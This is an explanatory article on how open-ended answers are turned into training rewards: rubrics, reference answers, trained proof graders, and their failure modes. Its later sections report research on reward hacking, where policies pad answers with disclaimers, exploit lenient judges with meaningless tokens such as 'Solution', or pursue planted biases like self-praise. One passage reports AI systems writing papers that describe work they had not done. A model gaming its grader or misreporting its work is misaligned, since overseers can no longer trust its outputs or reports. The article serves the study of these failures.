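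The differences between kinds of work don't fit Wei's law neatly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analysis tasks, but only 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25 per cent of those that involved code for running and serving models. Running the code is a fairly good check on the last two kinds of work, whereas the quality of communication depends more on a reader's judgement. The communication tasks may have been easier, or OpenAI may have counted success more generously. Whatever the reason, how easy a task is to check doesn't by itself predict how well current models do it.

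### Tests on open-ended research

Choosing and pursuing a research direction was the hardest of the four tasks to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), tested this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper, carries out its own study, and submits the result to the paper's authors, who grade it as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because it hasn't been published, and the reviewers know the question unusually well.

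R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two cases in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did open-ended research. The agents had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model, computing credits and internet access. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help. Reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. They criticised the experimental design, unsupported conclusions and prose that was hard to follow.

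A better verifier might have helped these agents, but they also failed to act on the criticism they already had. Their automated reviewers found many of the faults that people later found. On one paper, the agent's own review process did not recommend acceptance in any of ten rounds, yet the agent kept working on unpromising ideas and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Both agents spent less than half their budgets.

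Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, one of whom was also an author of the study, had their own answers to compare with the agents' work. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues wanted such a test because of speculation that AI would soon automate AI research as a whole. Many evaluations had prompted this speculation by finding that agents could make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify.

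Inc. Russia reports a larger experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave nine AI systems the same 15 open problems each, set by ten specialists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers. It was also one of the nine systems, and it produced the most papers without violations, 11 out of 15. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Readers should therefore treat the ranking of the systems with some caution.

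Some of these failures are easier to check than research quality in general. Papers contained figures that contradicted the systems' own logs, and a program could compare the two. If developers rewarded models when the figures matched the logs, invented results might become rarer. But models would not learn from that reward which questions justify a week of computing. According to the Russian report, OpenAI researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas.

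The gap also appears outside research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

These tests are evidence against the claim that training on checkable tasks has already made models competent at everything else, but they don't measure how much that training improves other work. A model could get much better at research through training on maths and code and still write a paper that deserves rejection. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give a model the same open-ended tasks before and after that training, and have people grade both sets of results without knowing which was which.

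## How are open-ended answers turned into rewards?

No program can check whether a legal memo gives sound advice, so training a model to write one requires another source of reward. One option is a reward model trained on people's preferences, which has the weaknesses that Gao and colleagues measured. Other methods keep more of the advantages of verifiable rewards. These methods, listed from most to least similar to a program's check, are comparing the answer with a reference answer, measuring the probability the policy assigns to the reference, scoring the answer against a rubric, and training a model specially to grade. All of them automate the scoring but still depend on somebody's judgement of what a good answer is.

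### Comparing an answer with a reference

The smallest change is to keep the reference answer and have a language model compare the policy's answer with it. Huang and colleagues did this for the maths answers that their rules had rejected. With this method, the reference answer can be a paragraph instead of a number.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used a language model judge's ratings as rewards for answers to medical questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. In one run, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 for general quality. In another, it also saw a reference answer and rated how well the policy's answer compared. On 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, the first policy scored 23.9 per cent and the second 31.7 per cent. The reference answer presumably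 helped because the judge needed less medical knowledge of its own.

The method has also worked across subjects. Gunjal and colleagues cite a study in which a single reward model supervised training in medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics without being adjusted for any of them.

Here, people contribute the reference answer. Clinicians had approved one for many HealthBench conversations. A reference defines what counts as right when experts would agree on the substance, but a request for a research plan has many good answers, so a policy may lose reward for proposing a sound plan that differs from the reference.

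### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer with reference answers can also do without a separate grader. In VeriFree, the method that *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces, the policy reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The training system then inserts the reference answer y* where the policy's own answer would go, and calculates the probability that the policy would have written it:

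r = π(y*|x, z).

A reward based on the probability of the reference answer y* is closely related to the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. If only y* counts as correct, π(y*|x, z) is the average right-or-wrong reward the policy would earn by answering many times after the same reasoning z. Suppose one piece of reasoning makes y* 2 per cent likely and another makes it 10 per cent likely. If the policy answers once after each, both answers will be wrong 88 per cent of the time, and the policy then learns nothing about which reasoning was better. The probabilities still differ in those cases, so a reward based on them is less sparse.

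Training follows the gradient

∇J = E[ π(y*|x, z) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y*|x, z)) ].

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of reasoning that leads towards the reference answer. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer itself, through imitation weighted by the reward.

The probability of a long reference answer is hard to use as a reward because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small change in one token's probability can change it greatly. *RLPR* (2025) gives an example with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, which makes the product 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, but the average of the three only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* reports that its probability reward was high when the policy's own answer resembled the reference in meaning and low otherwise. This is encouraging,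 but the link between reward and quality may weaken under training, as it did for ROUGE when Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser on it.

A person still supplies the reference answer, and now its wording matters too. If the reference is 8/5 but the policy's reasoning leads it to write 1.6, the policy may assign a low probability to 8/5. Short answers with one usual form mostly avoid this problem, but a two-page legal memo doesn't, because a lawyer could phrase the same advice in many ways.

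### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric does not require one correct answer. Suppose someone writes that their father has sudden chest pain and asks what to do. A rubric for this request might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells them to call an ambulance | 5 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Advises them to wait and see | −4 |

A language model reads the answer and decides whether each criterion applies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into the reward

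R = [ Σ_{wₖ>0} wₖgₖ + Σ_{wₖ<0} |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it does not. An answer earns the weight of each good feature it has and of each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language, asks nothing about symptoms and does not suggest waiting scores

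(5 + 0 + 2 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14 ≈ 0.79.

If the answer also suggested waiting, it would score 7/14. An empty answer would score 4/14 because it avoids that fault. In Mahmoud and colleagues' own data, every weight was positive, so an empty answer earned nothing for avoiding faults.

The weights determine how much meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. An answer that recommends an ambulance in medical jargon, without asking about symptoms, scores 9/14, the same as one that asks about symptoms in plain language but never mentions an ambulance. Whoever chose these weights probably did not mean the two answers to be equally good. Booth and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they ranked four states sensibly but forgot that rewards add up.

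Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. With several criteria, an imperfect answer can earn partial credit, so the reward is less sparse. But a model has to decide whether each criterion applies, and some models do this better than others. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1 per cent of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9 per cent and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9 per cent. Most of Qwen's errors were false positives.

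### Who writes the criteria?

HealthBench shows how much work it takes for experts to write rubrics. Its 5,000 conversations have 48,562 criteria, about ten each, written by 262 physicians, according to a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or referring an urgent case for care, and carries positive or negative points. The physicians therefore decided what a good reply to each person should contain and how many points each part should carry.

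Experts wrote HealthBench's criteria for a test, but a training set can be far larger. According to the survey, expert rubrics are prohibitively expensive for routine use. At HealthBench's rate of about ten criteria per prompt, 130,000 prompts would need about 1.3 million criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics instead, with reference answers as a guide. Each rubric had at least seven criteria, which the model labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending about 150 units and explaining why the full dose would be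 unsafe, so the writer of the reference answer effectively sets the dose that the policy learns to recommend.

The team tested two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. One added up weighted verdicts, much like the formula above. The other showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall, but makes it harder to see why an answer scored well. Compared with a rating that used neither a rubric nor a reference, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

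A separate experiment, which included the run with reference answers described earlier, shows where the gain on HealthBench came from:

| What guided training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
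| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference was barely better than the reference alone, although the paper reports the difference as significant. The model's rubrics matched the physicians' only when the model had a good answer to work from, so expert knowledge still entered the reward through the reference.

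The choice of weights mattered less than one might expect. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls did not help because models predict poorly which mistakes a policy will make.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored HealthBench, so the gains there may partly come from the policy learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key.

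### Checklists without reference answers

Requests from ordinary users don't come with reference answers. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), built checklists from 130,000 such requests. When they asked a model to turn a request into a checklist, it tended to restate the request. They got better checklists by first having four small models answer the request, then asking the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to list the ways an answer could fail and weight each item from 0 to 100.

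The larger model also scored each answer on each item 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the model wrote one, and the team weighted the program's result equally with the model's score. The policy produced two answers to each request. The team kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on some item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour the better answer without a separate reward model.

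The table compares the results with those from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same judge without a checklist. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure its win rate against a version of GPT-4 on general requests.

| Source of feedback | IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
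|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge alone | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved every score, though the gain on this version of IFEval is negligible. Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title holds for detailed instructions but not for general requests. Skywork also predicted people's preferences more accurately than the checklists did, scoring 89.9 against 80.7 per cent on difficult chat comparisons, but more accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better results when used for training.

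When a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the program and the judge without a checklist each gave 100 points to a correct translation and 100 to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, the judge had to consider whether the text was in Spanish and translated the sentence accurately, and it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

This process involves hardly any human judgement apart from the request itself. The researchers did write one criterion by hand, which they added to every checklist. It requires a direct answer in a suitable tone, because early policies had learned to describe an answer instead of giving it.

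Other methods of writing rubrics fall between expert and automatic writing. The survey describes some that compare preferred and rejected answers to find what separates them, and others in which a model drafts a rubric and experts correct it once. The second approach saves the experts' time but still lets them decide what the final rubric contains. Chen, Han and colleagues also warn that a poor rubric can be worse than none, because it can mislead the grader.

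### Rubrics alongside program checks

Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the result, because bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. The survey describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which a rubric penalised spurious steps in maths solutions that a right-or-wrong reward would accept. Another study used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either alone.

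For code, Raghavendra and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics* (January 2026) has a model write criteria for a particular repository, then score proposed fixes without running them. The survey reports that the scores agreed closely with test results, although OpenAI's audits found many repository tests to be faulty. This agreement makes rubrics attractive where running the code is slow or impossible, but the survey presents the method as a way to choose among finished fixes, not as a training reward. In training, a system called StitchCUDA pairs a rubric with a reward for code that runs correctly, so that a policy gains nothing from code that satisfies the rubric but does not work.

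In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using both kinds of check in a single rubric. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. Criteria that require understanding language go to a judge, which isn't given the image and so can't fill in details that the answer left out.

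They also limit how far meeting one criterion can make up for failing another. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and an answer that clearly fails an essential one earns no reward. If advice to call an ambulance were essential, an answer that left it out would earn nothing, however plain its language.

On three sets of training data, this method's average score over 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than RLVR's. The team picked the saved version of each model with the best test scores, which inflates both methods' results but probably leaves the comparison fair. A person still provides the correct values for the program. Language models wrote the criteria and decided which were essential.

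### Training the grader

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it could not reliably check them. Ten months later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) described how the company had trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. DeepSeek first had a model write proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

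The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score s′. It has no reference solution. If the experts' score was s, and the output has the right format, the grader earns

1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this reward, a grader that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if it has invented the faults. DeepSeek therefore had experts score the grader's written analyses as well, and used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grader's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the improvement may reflect the meta-verifier's biases, since the same model was used for both training and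 measurement.

The policy that writes proofs learns from the grader's score, and also has to assess its own proof. Its reward, if the format is right, is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis).

A complete proof can earn the full reward of 1 if the policy also rates it as complete. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the policy describes its faults well, and 0 if the policy rates it as complete. Without the reward for accurate self-assessment, the policy tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

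As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new examples to keep up. DeepSeek gradually automated the labelling of these examples:

1. The grader analyses each new proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier checks several times whether they are real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score.
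4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof receives a 1.
5. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. It relies on repeated analysis and on the fact that faults are easier to confirm than to find. If each analysis has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a fault and the chances are independent, 64 analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the grader cannot detect a certain kind of fault, more analyses will not help, and a proof with that fault will enter the training data with a score of 1.

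People wrote the grading rules, and experts scored the first proofs and the first analyses. The experts later compared automatic labels with their own judgement and found that the two agreed well. Models supplied the rest, so this comparison is the main protection against an error that the grader and the meta-verifier share.

Experts also marked the final model's competition proofs, which tests the result without relying on either grader. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, the proofs scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. The model used a lot of computing time. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a competition problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

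## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers in two ways. It can exploit grader error by writing answers that the grader wrongly credits with meeting a criterion. It can also exploit an incomplete rubric by meeting the criteria while getting worse at something no criterion covers. Let R be the reward in training, R* the reward the same rubric would give under a perfect grader, and Q the true quality of the answer on the same scale. Then

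R − Q = (R − R*) + (R* − Q).

The grader's error is R − R*, and the rubric's error is R* − Q. A better grader reduces only the grader's error. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the two errors separately.

### A weak grader and a strong one

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that often gives undeserved credit, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. The team used a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a stand-in for a perfect grader. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in the training reward.

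Every 25 training steps, the team tested the policy on 300 prompts and identified the criteria that the training grader had started crediting since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

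Random grading errors alone could raise the share of new credits that are false, because the grader keeps making them after the policy stops improving. But they would not explain why the weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450.

Scores on HealthBench rose and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had measured with reward models. Under the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 21.4 per cent to 29.3 per cent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 per cent by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 31.6 per cent. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel, but the share of new credits that were undeserved still started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

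The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75. These scores support calling GPT-4o-mini the weak grader, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits counted as errors in the strong-grader runs may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues call their error rates lower bounds because a credit counts as an error only if every panel model rejects it, but this assumes that unanimous rejections are correct.

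### Three ways to give credit wrongly

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. The team used one language model to describe what went wrong in each case and another to sort the descriptions, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and use the earlier case of someone whose father has sudden chest pain.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer does |
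|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells them to call an ambulance and keep him resting | Tells them to call an ambulance |
| Infers something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | Explains that delay can damage the heart | Tells them to call an ambulance at once |
| Accepts something related | 29.4% | Asks whether the pain has spread to his arm or jaw | Asks how bad the pain is |

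In each case, a vaguer or shorter statement gets the same reward as the one the criterion requires, so training doesn't push the policy to write the fuller one. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong grader, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to write more of the answers that graders already tended to misread, rather than to have found new ways to exploit them.

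### When the rubric leaves something out

In the second part of the experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Since the same models judged both times, a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

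When they judged without the rubric, the panel models also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly rewarded inclusion. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and 8.6 per cent was for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the policy's score on criteria that reward inclusion rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. A policy can add much the same disclaimer to almost any medical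 answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

It is easier to list what an answer should contain than what could be wrong with it. A doctor can list the half-dozen things that a reply about chest pain needs, but not every false statement it might make about aspirin or every paragraph that would delay the call for an ambulance. A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" covers many faults, but the grader has to check every claim, which is harder than noticing whether the answer mentions a symptom. And if the criterion is graded yes or no, false statements after the first don't lower its score any further.

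Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30 per cent chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points. It also has a 30 per cent chance of introducing the answer's first false statement, which costs 2 points. Adding the paragraph changes the score by an average of

0.3 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.9,

so training favours adding it. Once the answer contains a false statement, the average gain from another such paragraph rises to 1.5.

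Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, longer answers met more of the criteria that reward inclusion (correlation 0.53), but length had almost no relation to the other criteria. They did not change the weights and train again, which would have tested the cause directly. They also ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance.

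The judges' instructions may also have exaggerated the decline. Even without the rubric, the instructions listed conciseness among five qualities to rate and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Factual correctness depended on the number of false claims. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was hardly related to the number of criteria met. A longer answer gives a patient more chances to be misled, but the policy did not necessarily become more likely to get any given claim wrong.

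The split was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5 per cent of the weight goes to correctness and avoiding faults. Excluding prompts where either kind of judging ended in a tie, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57 per cent of prompts, compared with 82 per cent in the main test. This fits the explanation, though the two tests differed in their prompts as well as their weights.

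The same policy had gained about ten points on HealthBench's own scoring. That score also comes from a rubric, so it can't fully show what rubrics omit. The same doubt applies to some of the gains Gunjal and colleagues reported on HealthBench.

### Which weaknesses does a policy find?

GPT-4o-mini has many weaknesses, and Mahmoud and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted a known bias in the grader. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds two scores. One judge applies the rubric as usual, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen feature:

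J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers can see both parts, so they know when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction following and health questions with four biases: towards certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the favored feature was more common early in training in answers that did the task well, and a ratio below 1 means that it was less common in those answers.

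| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

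Training without a planted bias produced test scores of 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for health. On both tasks, hacking started earlier for features that tended to accompany good answers, probably because rewarding good answers also made those features more common. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. With only six runs, these results are suggestive at best.

CHERRL shows more clearly than Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment that a bias in the grader can cause hacking, but its biases are artificial, and each adds the same bonus whenever the favored feature appears. It also tests only grader error, because the clean score comes from a model applying the rubric and would not reveal a fault that the rubric omits.

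Some real graders have weaknesses just as crude. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed one when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted as correct. They tested ten meaningless answers, including a blank space and a colon, on several judges that could see the reference answer. On questions from many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted them 66 per cent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51 per cent and GPT-4o 10 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1 per cent, although on a second set of questions o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8 per cent of the time. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

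A judge that accepts a meaningless answer does no harm in training if the policy never writes one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = N × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts),

where N is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their experiments. If the policy writes "{" in 3 per cent of its answers and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the pattern earns about 4.6 rewards per step.

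To test the idea, they put 14 such patterns into a policy's fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained it on maths problems against several judges. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, and the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

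The model never exploited a judge on easy problems. On hard problems, a meaningless answer is often the only one in its GRPO group to earn a reward, so it gets a large advantage.

Without the planted examples, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. It had written the planted patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded one only about every 36 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which weakness a policy will find first than of whether an ordinary policy will find one. Zhao and colleagues' policy did find one without planted examples. These judges compared maths answers with a reference. A grader that had to approve 20 separate criteria would presumably give a one-word answer less reward.

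### Reducing grader error

One remedy is to retrain the grader on answers it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. After training on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples, the grader accepted almost no meaningless answers, even ones that were not in the training data. On ordinary answers, the 7-billion-parameter version's grades still closely matched those of human judges.

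Giving a program the parts it can check also helps, as does hiding the correct values and the image from the language model. To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad answers and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit:

| Grading method | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
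| Model can see the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Model can see the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

All four methods were about 95 per cent accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested them only on those would have no reason to prefer one. The full method still gave undeserved credit to nearly one in five answers written to fool it. It reduces grader error, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality can remain a bottleneck.

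*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the grader and the full rubric unchanged. At each training step, it drops a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria and scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the rest. Suppose a policy opens every answer with a tidy summary, which satisfies a criterion about good organisation whatever the summary contains. With dropout, the summary earns that credit only at steps that use the criterion.

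They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and measured progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave, in per cent, on separate test sets.

| Test | Best score, no dropout | Best score, 50% dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medical) | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
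| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised late scores by about 2 and 7 points but did not stop the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would produce a better model than using dropout and training for too long. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

The smaller gain, 2 points on HealthBench-Hard, may also be chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting once, but they repeated the medical run with 50 per cent dropout on a 4-billion-parameter model. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, a difference larger than the gain. The science result is more convincing because some dropout setting helped at all three model sizes, and the improvement was greatest for the largest model.

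Dropping criteria independently works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report. When they gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, the late medical score fell to 27.0.

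The stronger judge rejected fewer of the credits the weak grader gave after dropout, which suggests that the policy relied less on the weak grader's errors. But the stronger judge also used a rubric, so these results don't show whether dropout helps with qualities that rubrics omit.

Another option is to stop training before the damage starts. The training grader's score is no guide, because it keeps rising, and checking with a panel of leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, sample answers y, and compare how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

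Δ = average of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, C)] per token.

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same response without the rubric as it would with it. When shown the medical rubrics, the original model already followed them well, with a panel score of 0.75. Without them, the policy never scored above 0.38 under the weak grader. Training mostly taught the policy to anticipate criteria it could already meet.

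In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. In the medical runs with the weak grader, at all three model sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero left the panel's score at most 0.13 per cent below its best. This was a small improvement over stopping when the training grader's score peaked, which left the panel's score 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below its best.

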